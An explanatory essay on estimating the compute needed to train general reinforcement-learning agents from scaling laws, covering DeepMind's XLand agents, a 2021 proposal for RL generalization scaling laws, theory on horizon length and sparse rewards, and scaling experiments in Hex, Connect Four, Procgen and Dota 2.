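# Estimating the compute needed to train general agents from scaling laws, and what the estimate would be used for

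## The question, and the concepts needed to follow it

A general agent is an AI system that pursues goals competently over a wide range of tasks, including tasks it never trained on. Its training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train it. Developers only learn how much compute a general agent of a given ability needs after training one, so researchers try to estimate the amount beforehand from smaller systems and easier tasks. They mainly use scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate performance to compute, model size or the amount of training data.

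People want the estimate mainly to predict when some developer could afford to train a general agent, which they can do by also tracking how fast budgets grow and hardware gets cheaper. A forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability is called a timeline. If the training would take ten times the compute of the largest run so far, a safety researcher has good reason to study the kinds of system that already exist, but if it would take a billion times as much, slower and more basic research looks more promising. Funders and regulators face similar choices.

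### Compute, rewards and power laws

The compute needed to train a language model is simple enough to calculate by hand. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Running the model forward takes two of the six, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes the other four. Training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens therefore takes about $2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP.

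Those models learned by pretraining, which is now the first stage of building a language model. The model predicts the next token at every position in a very large body of text, and the right answer is the token that actually comes next. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better.

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent acts in an environment (a game, a simulator or some other task setting) and receives rewards instead of being shown the right answers. An algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, so that it earns more reward. An agent trained from scratch starts with a more or less random policy. Training makes actions followed by above-average reward more likely and the others less likely, but if random behaviour never earns a reward, the agent learns nothing. The amount of experience the agent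 needs, and therefore the compute, depends heavily on the environment.

Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss of a language model falls along a power law as compute grows. If $C$ is compute in petaflop-days (one is $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP), and the developer chooses model size and data well, their fit comes to roughly

$$L = 2.66 \times C^{-0.05}.$$

The predicted loss is 2.66 at one petaflop-day, 2.37 at ten and 2.11 at a hundred. The exponent, 0.05, determines how steeply the loss falls. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent, and halving it would take about a million times the compute. The coefficient, 2.66, sets the level of the whole curve. Its exact value depends on how text is split into tokens, but a method with the same exponent and a coefficient one tenth lower would reach any given loss with about an eighth of the compute.

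This curve is a straight line on axes marked in powers of ten, so it is easy to extend. The trend held in the original experiments as compute grew by a factor of 100 million. However, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that different experimental regimes can have different slopes, so a scaling law is a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem.

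### XLand

These laws described the prediction of text. In July 2021 the AI laboratory DeepMind announced agents that had learned to play a very large family of games, and it became pressing to know what similar laws for agents would look like. Earlier game-playing systems had to train separately for each game. The new agents trained in XLand, a program that generates three-dimensional worlds and games to play in them.

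*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) defines a task as a world, a game and the policies of the other players. A world is the starting state of a simulated arena, including its terrain, its movable objects and the positions and gadgets of the players. A game assigns one goal to each player. In hide and seek, for instance, one player's goal is to see the opponent and the other's is to stay out of sight. A goal combines elementary statements, such as "the purple sphere is near the opponent", using "and", "or" and "not". At every time step, a player receives a reward of 1 if its goal is true and 0 otherwise, and play stops after 900 steps, or two minutes. There are more than $10^{16}$ possible terrains on a grid of nine by nine tiles, and about 200 elementary statements can be combined into more than $10^{37}$ two-player games.

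DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) describes agents that started from scratch, without human examples, while the training program kept picking tasks that were neither too hard nor too easy for them. Each agent in the fifth and last generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks, drawn from about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. The agents earned some reward on every held-out test task that a human could solve, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. A single rewarded step was enough to count, so this result doesn't show that they played well. Perhaps more telling, 30 minutes of further training on a new and complex task brought large gains, while agents trained on it from scratch often failed completely.

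Readers who followed AI safety disagreed about how this affected timelines. Some thought XLand was to agents what the first GPT was to language models, a proof of concept that would become formidable with a few more orders of magnitude of compute. Others expected the agents to fail outside XLand, because its physics never changed and its goals came from a very limited logical language. *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*, an explanatory essay for non-specialists, did not discuss timelines, because whether they should get longer or shorter depended on too many prior beliefs. A commenter on the essay who had worked on smaller RL projects of this kind thought that building ever more realistic worlds would be prohibitively expensive, and that such agents would almost certainly need prior knowledge from pretraining or some other source.

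### The 2021 proposal

*Proposal: Scaling laws for RL generalization*, by Meulemans, Lindner and Dorner, answered that both camps lacked a measurement. A language model trains on text in the same language as its later tasks, whereas XLand is far from any real workplace. Extrapolating from XLand requires knowing how compute grows with performance, with the complexity of the problem, and perhaps with the problem's closeness to real applications. Language-model scaling laws leave out the last two. The proposal compares this to OpenAI training and testing GPT-3, its large language model of 2020, only on sentences in the vocabulary of basic English. It would be unclear how far to trust the resulting curve as a guide to models of unrestricted language.

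One commenter replied that scaling curves look much the same across kinds of data, model designs and levels of noise, and usually differ in the coefficient rather than the exponent. But the commenter was thinking of prediction loss, and granted that nobody knew how much the diversity of training data matters for performance on later tasks, or even how to measure diversity. That is a large concession for agents, because the dispute is about competence on unfamiliar tasks. A change in the coefficient also matters when the exponent is small, as the eightfold saving in the example above shows.

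Meulemans and colleagues designed an experiment that fixes a level of performance and measures the compute needed to reach it. The experimenter first draws a large set of unseen test tasks and puts the scores on a common scale, ideally one that runs from the result of a random policy to that of the best possible policy. An agent passes if it exceeds a set threshold on all or almost all of the tasks. The test doesn't use an average because high scores on some tasks could hide failure on others. The simpler form of the test uses new tasks of the same kind as the training tasks. A harder form adds colours, objects or whole games that were absent from training. Meulemans and colleagues allowed that agents might never reach the threshold on the harder form, even in simple environments.

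Next, the experimenter varies the size of the problem while keeping the training algorithm the same. The four proposed dimensions were chosen because each enlarges the set of policies that training has to search.

| Dimension | What to vary in XLand | What to vary in a simpler 2D environment |
|---|---|---|
| State space (situations that can arise) | Area of the world, permitted terrain, number and types of objects | Size of the environment, number of objects |
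| Game space (goals an agent can receive) | Types of elementary statement, and how many a goal may combine | Number of elementary statements available for goals |
| Action space (what an agent can do) | Actions other than movement, such as throwing | Extra actions, such as picking up objects |
| Other players | Number of players | Number of players, and their policies if they are not learning alongside the agent |

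Some of these are harder to adjust than others. For example, removing a direction of movement could stop an agent from exploring, and letting it jump could make some tasks trivial.

The last step is to record the compute each agent used before it passed, either in FLOP or as running time on a fixed type of chip. Since a bigger world also takes more compute to simulate, the proposal suggests varying network size and the number of training samples independently, to separate the compute used for learning from the compute used by the simulator.

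If the results followed a power law, the compute needed with $n$ objects in the world would be $k \times n^{\beta}$, where $k$ is the coefficient and $\beta$ the exponent. A hundred times as many objects would require ten thousand times the compute if $\beta = 2$, and a hundred million times if $\beta = 4$. That difference could determine whether anyone could afford to train the system. The authors wanted to find a separate law for each dimension first, then study how the dimensions interact, and ideally arrive at one simple formula for all of them. Five settings on each of four dimensions already make 625 combinations to run, so they suggested looking for a single aggregate measure of complexity in environments that need little compute and then applying it to environments that need more.

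They described a large and a small version of the project. The large version would use XLand itself, which DeepMind had not released and which was expensive to run. If the original work had taken a large share of DeepMind's available compute, even DeepMind might have been unable to repeat it many times. The small version would use flat worlds with very simple physics, small networks and only the core of DeepMind's training method. They thought only the large version could really inform timelines, while the small one could show whether the large one was worth the money. Cheaper tools have since narrowed the gap between the two. A developer of XLand-MiniGrid, a fast grid-world version of the idea, later wrote in a comment on the proposal that eight GPUs could run a trillion steps in under 40 hours. That is five times the experience of one of DeepMind's final agents, though in a far simpler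 world.

The researchers warned that clean scaling laws for this kind of generalization might not exist, because RL has complications that supervised learning lacks, such as the need to explore. The form of a law might also change with the definition of adequate performance. The dimensions of complexity might not combine into one formula, and results from toy worlds might not hold in larger ones. The researchers also doubted whether real applications resemble more complex versions of XLand. This last doubt is the hardest to resolve, because more runs inside XLand cannot settle it.

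### From a scaling law to a decision

For measurements like these to alter what anyone does, five things have to hold in turn.

1. A scaling law exists, meaning that compute rises with the difficulty and variety of tasks along a curve regular enough to fit.
2. The law covers the target. A curve fitted on test environments still has to describe the work that a general agent would do.
3. It yields a compute figure, and one precise enough to be informative. A range of ten orders of magnitude would leave most people's opinions where they were.
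4. The figure yields a date, once forecasters add assumptions about spending, hardware and algorithmic progress (improvement in methods that reaches the same result with less compute).
5. The date changes a decision.

Most of the authors' own doubts concern the first two steps. In the comments on the fifth step, a defender of the proposal argued that better forecasts help people choose the right research and hedge between scenarios. A critic questioned whether that was worth any acceleration of AI.

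Agents have changed since 2021, and much of their training now starts from a pretrained language model, as the commenter on XLand expected. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the other methods of modern AI as mostly harnessing what a model has gained from learning to predict a very large body of data. RL is a second stage of training. As Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, it teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things, and pretraining loss does not depend on it.

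The second stage can make a large difference with little compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which had extra training in reasoning and used more computation when answering. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 48 to 77 per cent with a small amount of additional compute. According to Epoch AI, using the same compute for more pretraining would have changed little, but the reasoning training works only on a strong pretrained base.

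An estimate for agents of this type therefore has to count the compute of both stages and include some measure of how good the model was when RL began. A law fitted only to the RL stage would omit the compute used to train the base model, and a law for pretraining loss would omit what RL adds. The measures of difficulty also need replacing, because counts of the objects in a simulated room or the statements in a goal have no obvious equivalent when the task is to repair a large program.

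## What theory says about the cost of longer and harder tasks

Meulemans and colleagues chose dimensions of difficulty that enlarge the set of policies an agent could follow. That set grows so fast that training a general agent would be infeasible if compute had to grow with it. Other theoretical results give much slower growth for some tasks, and equally fast growth for others that look quite small. The rate of growth depends largely on how often the agent earns a reward and how much information the reward provides.

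### Counting policies

A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same situation. With $A$ actions, $S$ states (situations) and $G$ games, it assigns one action to each of the $S \times G$ combinations of state and game, so there are $A^{S \times G}$ possible policies. Four actions, 100 states and 10 games give $4^{1000}$ policies, or about $10^{602}$. Doubling the number of games squares the number of possible policies.

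An agent that tried these policies one by one would never finish, but specifying any one of them takes only 2,000 bits, two for each of the 1,000 choices. If the agent can learn each choice separately, doubling the number of games only doubles the work. Meulemans and colleagues suspected that exponential growth was a severe overestimate, since rewards might quickly rule out most policies and an agent can treat similar states alike. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis on learning without assumptions about the environment, measures complexity by the logarithm of the number of policies. By that measure, the example's complexity grows only in proportion to $S \times G$.

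The number of policies is one of three quantities that limit how much experience an agent needs. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023) considers an agent that learns from episodes (complete attempts at a task) of $H$ steps, with a total reward between 0 and 1, and must find a policy whose average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. In the worst case, the number of episodes it needs is roughly the smallest of the three quantities, divided by $\varepsilon^2$. Each quantity corresponds to a way of learning. If the game counts as part of the state, the example has 1,000 states, and with ten steps per episode the quantities are as follows.

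| How the agent learns | What sets the cost | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Tries every policy | Number of policies | $10^{602}$ |
| Acts at random, then works out how each policy would have done | Number of action sequences, $A^H$ | About 1 million |
| Learns what each action does in each state | Number of state-action pairs | 4,000 |

The smallest of the three quantities is 4,000, so the enormous number of policies does not affect the cost here. But an agent that reads text or sees through a camera almost never meets exactly the same state twice, so the number of state-action pairs is enormous too. The number of action sequences may then be the smallest of the three, and it grows exponentially with the length of the task, from a million at ten steps to a trillion at twenty.

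This is still a worst case. Jia and colleagues describe a set of policies that each take action 1 in a single state and action 0 everywhere else. With enough states, all three quantities are at least $2^H$, which is about a billion for 30 steps. Yet the number of episodes needed grows only as $H^3$, because every policy takes action 1 at most once per episode. The number of episodes needed depends more on the variety of behaviour the policies can produce than on how many policies there are.

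Real environments have structure too, but nobody knows how to measure the structure that a deep network exploits. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) surveys results in which some measure of structure replaces the number of state-action pairs. For example, if rewards and transitions depend linearly on a few known features, the amount of data needed depends on the number of features. Steier warns that applying such a formula to the features of an arbitrary deep network can give false confidence.

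The policy count also exaggerates how much more training is needed when games are added. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) proved that learning $M$ reward functions in one shared world takes only about $\log M$ times as many episodes as learning one. That factor is 2.3 for ten games, and it would be about 13 for the 700,000 games that the last generation of XLand agents trained on, if they all shared one world. The factor is so small because actions have the same effects whatever the goal, so experience gathered in one game helps with the rest. Chen and Zhang's algorithm keeps a single model of the world and trains most on the games where its optimistic and cautious estimates of the achievable reward are furthest apart.

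The theorem requires a world with a limited number of states and an agent that knows all the reward functions beforehand, so it doesn't cover unfamiliar games. Its result is also about the number of episodes, not the number of operations. Before each episode the algorithm works out a new plan for every game, so the arithmetic per episode still grows in proportion to $M$. The saving is therefore large if running the environment takes most of the compute, and much smaller if learning does.

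### Horizon length

For environments with few enough states to list, theorists have largely settled how the amount of experience an agent needs depends on task length. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that, with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are necessary and sufficient to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best expected total reward, when each step can earn a reward of up to 1. Two of the three powers of $H$ come from the scale of the rewards, because the total can reach $H$ and an error of $\varepsilon$ is therefore a smaller fraction of it in a longer task. The third comes from letting the environment's rules change at every step.

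Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, capped the total reward at 1 and kept the rules fixed. They proved that the number of episodes needed grows only with powers of the logarithm of the episode length $H$, refuting a 2018 conjecture that it must grow at least as a power of $H$. However, their bound grows roughly as the fifth power of the number of states. *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* (2020) later gave the first computationally efficient algorithm with logarithmic growth. Even so, compute grows at least in proportion to episode length, because each step requires a decision.

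*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) derives a result for methods that adjust a neural network directly. It defines the horizon length, $h$, as the number of steps over which the algorithm credits rewards to earlier actions, which can differ from the length of the task. The discount factor $\gamma = 1 - 2/(h+1)$ controls the horizon length, and a reward $k$ steps after an action is multiplied by $\gamma^k$. At $h = 1$, $\gamma$ is zero and only the immediate reward counts.

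Training adjusts the policy along a gradient, which the algorithm estimates from a sample of actions. For each action, it finds the change to the network that would make the action more likely, and multiplies this by how far the rewards that followed exceeded expectations. Now suppose that the steps are independent, so that an action affects only its own reward. All later rewards are then noise in the judgement of that action. The algorithm can learn their average and subtract it, but their random variation remains. If a single reward has variance $v$, the later rewards together add

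$$v(\gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \gamma^6 + \dots) = \frac{v\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2} = \frac{v}{4}\left(h + \frac{1}{h} - 2\right).$$

The action's own reward also contributes some variance, which doesn't depend on $h$. The variance of the gradient is therefore approximately

$$\Sigma + \Pi\left(h + \frac{1}{h} - 2\right).$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the noise inherent in the task, and $\Pi$ sets how much noise comes from crediting actions with rewards they did not cause. Both are matrices, but treating them as single numbers is enough to show the pattern. Averaging over $c$ times as many samples cuts the variance by a factor of $c$, so an algorithm can make up for extra noise with proportionally more samples. The number of samples needed to reach a given score is then a constant plus a term proportional to $h$, apart from the $1/h$ term, which soon becomes negligible as $h$ grows.

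If $\Sigma = 100$ and $\Pi = 1$, the variance is 100 at $h = 1$ and 354 at $h = 256$, so a horizon 256 times as long needs only about 3.5 times as many samples. A further tenfold increase, to $h = 2{,}560$, multiplies the samples by 7.5, which is already close to proportional growth. If $\Pi$ were also 100, going from $h = 1$ to $h = 256$ would multiply the samples by 255. The number of extra samples a longer horizon needs therefore depends on the ratio of the two kinds of noise, which Hilton and colleagues note varies with the network and the target score. On this analysis, once the horizon is long enough, the coefficient of the scaling law grows in proportion to $h$, but the exponent does not change. They were unsure whether any realistic tasks have horizons long enough for the fixed part of the variance to become negligible.

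The researchers tested the prediction on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. At every step the agent saw a random digit and named it, earning 1 if right and 0 if wrong. They trained networks of ten sizes, from about 60,000 to 32 million parameters, with horizon lengths from 1 to 256, and recorded how many digits each network had to see before it named 99 per cent correctly. A straight line with an intercept closely fitted the relationship between this number and the horizon length $h$. The fit was poorer for large networks and for short horizons, where the number needed sometimes fell as $h$ rose. The researchers suspected that badly tuned training settings were the cause.

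This is good evidence for the variance calculation, but the experiment's design guarantees the calculation's main assumption. The next digit is random whatever the agent does, so looking ahead has no benefit and raising $h$ only adds noise. The agent also doesn't have to explore, because every digit eventually appears and every answer gets immediate feedback. In most long tasks, early actions determine which situations arise later, and the agent has to find the actions that lead to useful ones. Forecasters who use an "effective horizon length" to scale up training data need it to include the extra data required for looking ahead and exploring.

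### Exploration and sparse rewards

A commenter on the 2021 proposal argued that a longer task can be easier because it leaves time to correct mistakes. A Go master with unlimited moves can build an advantage slowly, but would have to gamble on risky invasions if the game stopped after 70 moves. A manager who makes a bad appointment can replace the person later. Language models often solve more problems when they write out their working, even though this takes many more steps than answering directly. The commenter therefore doubted that a task's length reliably predicts how badly AI systems will do on it.

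These examples concern how well a competent agent can do, but finding a competent policy may still take a lot of compute. The same commenter illustrated this with a toy example in which an agent must walk $n$ steps along a line before it receives any reward. If the agent chooses between two directions at random and starts again after each wrong step, it needs about a thousand attempts on average for ten steps and a billion for thirty. A single recording of an expert could remove the need for nearly all of these attempts. The difficulty therefore depends on the information the agent starts with as well as on the task.

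*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) makes a similar calculation for language models. If a model succeeds with probability $p$, it can take on the order of $1/p$ attempts to estimate even one component of the gradient reliably. At a success rate of one in a million, it could take about a million attempts before useful learning starts. Pretraining that raises the rate to one in a hundred would cut this to about a hundred.

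Giving partial credit also helps. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a task in which a model has to produce a particular sequence and ordinarily earns nothing unless the whole sequence appears. The paper replaces this reward with one based on edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the model's output into the target. Outputs closer to the target then earn more, so the model can learn before its first success. For most valuable work, though, nobody has such a convenient way to measure how close an attempt is to being right.

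Withholding rewards until the end of a task does not necessarily make learning infeasible. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) compares rewarding each step separately with giving a single total for the whole attempt. For an agent that learns from existing records, it shows that the total is enough if the records cover the relevant situations well, although the agent may need more data, by a factor at most polynomial in the number of steps. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives a comparable result for agents that gather their own experience, provided that different policies don't lead to situations that differ too widely and that suitable functions can represent the rewards and their long-run value.

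Chen and colleagues also constructed a two-step task whose reward depends on $d$ unknown quantities. With a reward after each step, the number of attempts needed grows roughly as $d^2$, but with only one reward at the end it grows exponentially with $d$. So even a very short task can take a huge number of attempts to learn. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) proves exponential lower bounds on the data needed when an attempt counts as a success only if every step succeeds, even if the records cover all the relevant situations. Plenty of real work has roughly this form, such as writing a program that fails unless all its parts are correct. Theory alone isn't enough to identify which jobs are this hard to learn, because that depends on how their rewards combine and what feedback is available along the way.

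### Information per episode

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord also measures the shortage of feedback in long tasks in bits, comparing pretraining with RL for language models. In pretraining, a model receives the correct token after every prediction. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but much of the text is predictable, so Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of information for most of training. In RL, the model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it receives feedback on whether its answer was right. That feedback provides at most one bit, or 0.0001 bits per token.

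Longer tasks widen the gap in information per token between pretraining and RL. Ord guessed that a frontier model in 2025 would produce about a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour and a half, so RL would provide about a millionth of a bit per token. By these figures, pretraining provides between 30,000 and 3 million times as much information per token as RL.

The exploration problem can also be measured in bits. A verdict carries a full bit of information only if success and failure are equally likely. At a success rate of 1 per cent, the average verdict carries about 0.08 bits, and at one in a million, about 0.00002.

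All of these figures are upper limits. Ord points out that a model may not absorb all the information available, and that much of it is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a website. But the bit that reveals whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant. Counting bits works well when they all matter equally. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* reports a small independent experiment with 60 training runs, in which models memorised a random number either by seeing it or by being told only whether a guess was right. The experiment found the predicted gap. With 1,000 possible numbers, one look reveals the answer, while guessing takes about 500 attempts on average. However, few useful skills resemble memorising a random number.

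*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, notes that RL often greatly improves language models within a few hundred or thousand training steps, and sometimes within ten. It argues that this is possible because the information RL provides is more relevant to the task. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting everything, so most of its information has little to do with any particular task, while the reward in RL depends only on succeeding at the task. Developers can also train a model to imitate its own successful attempts token by token, which supplies far more bits per attempt than the RL reward does. If only the number of bits mattered, this should easily beat RL, but according to the essay it usually does worse.

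Denser feedback helps when it is relevant, but by less than the bit count implies. *SRPO* (2026) describes a method in which a model that has reflected on its attempt teaches the same model without the reflection, giving feedback on every token. An output of $T$ tokens can then supply on the order of $T$ bits instead of one. The paper reports that methods of this type need 10 to 100 times fewer training steps than RL with a single final reward. For outputs of 10,000 tokens, the bit count taken literally would imply about 10,000 times fewer steps.

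Scarce information could still limit how much RL can teach. According to the 2026 essay, RL needs a strong pretrained base because a few bits can refine an existing skill but can't teach a language from scratch. This would also explain why game-playing agents trained from scratch needed so much experience. Ord suspects that the shortage mainly affects breadth, so that RL can take a model far beyond its starting point in the areas it trains on but doesn't bring the wide, unplanned improvements that came with more pretraining. If so, a general agent would need either a very broad pretrained base or RL on a very wide range of tasks, and an estimate based on a single task would leave out most of the compute.

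If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining for the same gain, its scaling law would differ from pretraining's only in the coefficient. The exponent gets worse if RL provides less information per unit of compute as training proceeds, which happens when developers move on to longer tasks that still end in a single reward signal. Suppose episode length grows in proportion to the number of episodes completed so far. Total compute then grows as the square of the number of episodes, so a hundred times the compute yields only ten times as many reward signals.

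## Experiments with agents trained from scratch on one game

Researchers can train agents of many sizes on a single game to check whether performance follows a regular curve. They need a measure of performance that changes smoothly with compute, and the game's own score often doesn't.

Hilton and colleagues illustrate the problem with StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooter from Procgen, a collection of simple video games with automatically generated levels. The agent earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for reaching the end of the level. It needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20. The score therefore climbs unevenly as compute grows, and a curve fitted to early training predicts later scores poorly.

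Designers also choose point values for their own reasons, and the same agents would produce a different curve if those values changed. In Craftax (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024), a survival game with nine floors, the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights increasingly dangerous creatures. The designers first gave 1 point for every achievement, but their agents usually died soon after entering the dungeons and so learned to avoid them. To encourage the agents to go in, the designers made the 65 achievements worth 1, 3, 5 or 8 points according to difficulty.

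### Elo ratings in board games

In a two-player game, researchers can rate agents by who beats whom. The Elo score, which comes from chess, is a rating whose differences correspond to the odds that one player beats another. If player A's rating is $d$ points higher than player B's, A's expected share of the points is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}.$$

A player rated 100 points above an opponent wins about 64 per cent of the time, and one rated 400 points above wins about 91 per cent. Ratings are logarithms of playing strength, and a 400-point lead means ten times the strength, which gives ten-to-one odds of winning. If the rating rises by a fixed number of points for every tenfold increase in compute, strength follows a power law in compute whose exponent is that number divided by 400.

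Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this for Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombic board, each trying to connect their own two sides. The agents learned with AlphaZero, a DeepMind algorithm that needs no human examples. A neural network suggests moves, a search through possible continuations improves on them, and the network learns from games it plays against itself using that search. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 to 9 cells wide, saved copies of them at intervals, and had the copies play each other, with 1,024 matches per pair. Training took about 500 GPU-hours in total.

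On every board, the best rating achievable with a given amount of compute started at the level of random play, then rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute until it levelled off at perfect play. An agent with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two-thirds of the games. Jones points out that the odds are the same if each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute and the highest number wins. More training in Hex may amount to sampling more strategies, though Jones treats the matching odds as a possible coincidence.

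Jones also varied the size of the problem, as Meulemans and colleagues later proposed doing for XLand. Each extra cell of board width multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, and the compute needed to improve on random play at all by four. Perfect play on a board 9 cells wide therefore took $7^6$, or about 118,000, times as much compute as on a board 3 cells wide. Compute grew exponentially with width, which is much less favourable than the power law Meulemans and colleagues hoped to find. If this trend continued, doubling the width from 9 to 18 would multiply the compute needed for perfect play by $7^9$, or about 40 million.

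Even so, the compute grew far more slowly than the number of board positions. Each cell can be empty, black or white, so the number of ways to fill the board rises from $3^9$ on the smallest board to $3^{81}$ on the largest, a factor of about $10^{34}$. The networks evidently learned patterns that apply to many positions.

The result most relevant to forecasting is that curves Jones fitted using only the smaller boards predicted the results on larger ones. The error started small and shrank exponentially as more boards were included in the fit. If this worked for every kind of difficulty, a forecaster could measure easy versions of a task and calculate the compute needed for a hard one. Jones cautioned that the smoothness of the curves might be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules. Prediction was also easier because a wider Hex board is the same game with the same goal, and few real tasks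 come in a comparable series of sizes.

Jones found that an agent trained with ten times as much compute could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search during play. An estimate of training compute is therefore meaningful only for a stated amount of compute per move.

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero agents on two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. Connect Four players drop tokens into a grid and try to line up four, with at most 7 moves to choose from each turn. Pentago players try to line up five and end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board, with up to 288 moves to choose from. Despite this difference, strength grew as compute to the power 0.55 in both games. With ample training, it grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago. The Connect Four trend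 broke only when agents came within 10 Elo points of a perfect player.

By the same calculation, Jones's exponent for Hex is about 1.3. An agent with ten times its opponent's compute would therefore win about 95 per cent of games in Hex, but only 78 per cent in Connect Four or Pentago. Neumann and Gros could not explain the gap. They suggested that it might come from the type of game, or from Jones varying the depth of the networks as well as their width. Evidently, an exponent measured on one board game cannot safely be used for another, even with the same learning algorithm.

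They also compared their law for the best network size with DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which were trained on Go, chess and shogi. Both networks were far smaller than the law recommended for the compute spent on them. If the law applied, DeepMind could have trained stronger players with the same compute by using networks up to a hundred times as large. Both systems improved slowly for long periods late in training, which is consistent with their networks being too small. But the law may not hold for these systems, because their games are much bigger than the ones used to derive it and their networks had a different design.

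### Intrinsic performance

Most single-agent games have no opponent against which to rate an agent, so Hilton and colleagues measured performance in units of compute. An agent's intrinsic performance is the least compute with which any model in the same family reaches the same score. Suppose that a large network averages 15 points on StarPilot after $10^{17}$ FLOP, and that a network of the best size would reach 15 points after $10^{16}$. Both then have an intrinsic performance of $10^{16}$ FLOP. This measure uses the score only to identify equally good agents, so it doesn't depend on whether 15 points is a little or a lot better than 10.

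Hilton and colleagues found that intrinsic performance, $I$, follows the law

$$I^{-\beta} = (N_c/N)^{\alpha_N} + (E_c/E)^{\alpha_E}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters in the network and $E$ is the number of steps the agent takes in the environment during training. Apart from $I$, the other symbols are positive constants fitted for each game. The first term on the right is the shortfall due to limited network size, and the second is the shortfall due to limited experience. The exponents $\alpha_N$ and $\alpha_E$ set how quickly these terms shrink as $N$ and $E$ grow. They also determine $\beta$, because the definition of $I$ requires that $1/\beta = 1/\alpha_N + 1/\alpha_E$.

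For the hard version of StarPilot, the fitted exponents are $\alpha_N = 0.453$, $\alpha_E = 0.533$ and $\beta = 0.245$, with $N_c = 0.00455$ and $E_c = 13.1$. Compute here is parameters times steps, which is proportional to FLOP. A network with 1 million parameters that trains for 100 million steps uses $10^{14}$ units. The size term is about 0.00017 and the experience term about 0.00021, which makes $I$ about $9 \times 10^{13}$, so hardly any of the compute is wasted. A network ten times as large that trains for a tenth as many steps uses the same compute, but the experience term rises to 0.00073 and $I$ falls to about $5 \times 10^{12}$. A network of a better size would have reached the same score with about a twentieth of the compute.

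There is thus a best network size for each compute budget $C$, and it grows in proportion to

$$C^{1/(1 + \alpha_N/\alpha_E)}.$$

Hilton and colleagues measured this exponent in three Procgen games (CoinRun, StarPilot and FruitBot), in a one-on-one version of the battle game Dota 2, and in the digit-naming task they used to study horizon length. The Procgen agents trained for 200 million steps, and the Dota 2 agents trained for 14 billion to 83 billion steps.

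| Domain | Exponent for best model size | Growth in best size for 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Procgen games | About 0.40 to 0.65 | 2.5 to 4.5 times |
| Dota 2, one against one | About 0.76 | 5.8 times |
| Digit naming | 0.66 to 0.80 | 4.6 to 6.3 times |
| Language models, for comparison | About 0.50 | 3.2 times |

An earlier, less careful measurement for language models had given 0.73, so exponents of this kind can change a lot when the method improves. Hilton and colleagues thought careful measurement might give about 0.5 everywhere, and considered their own results inconclusive. They had taken several compute budgets from different points of the same training run, although each budget may need its own run and settings. Some of the larger networks had also not trained for long enough. The team had to leave out the earliest part of training to get a good fit, and advised against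 relying on the precise values.

The differences in the coefficient are too large for such problems to explain. Dota 2 and the digit task with a horizon length of 1 have similar exponents, yet Hilton and colleagues calculated that a network of the same size needs to train about 2,000 times longer on Dota 2 to use compute efficiently. The equivalent gap between generating small images and generating text is only about 20-fold. Longer horizons are one plausible cause. Whatever the cause, someone who knew the exponent for a new task but borrowed the coefficient from another could be wrong by a factor of thousands.

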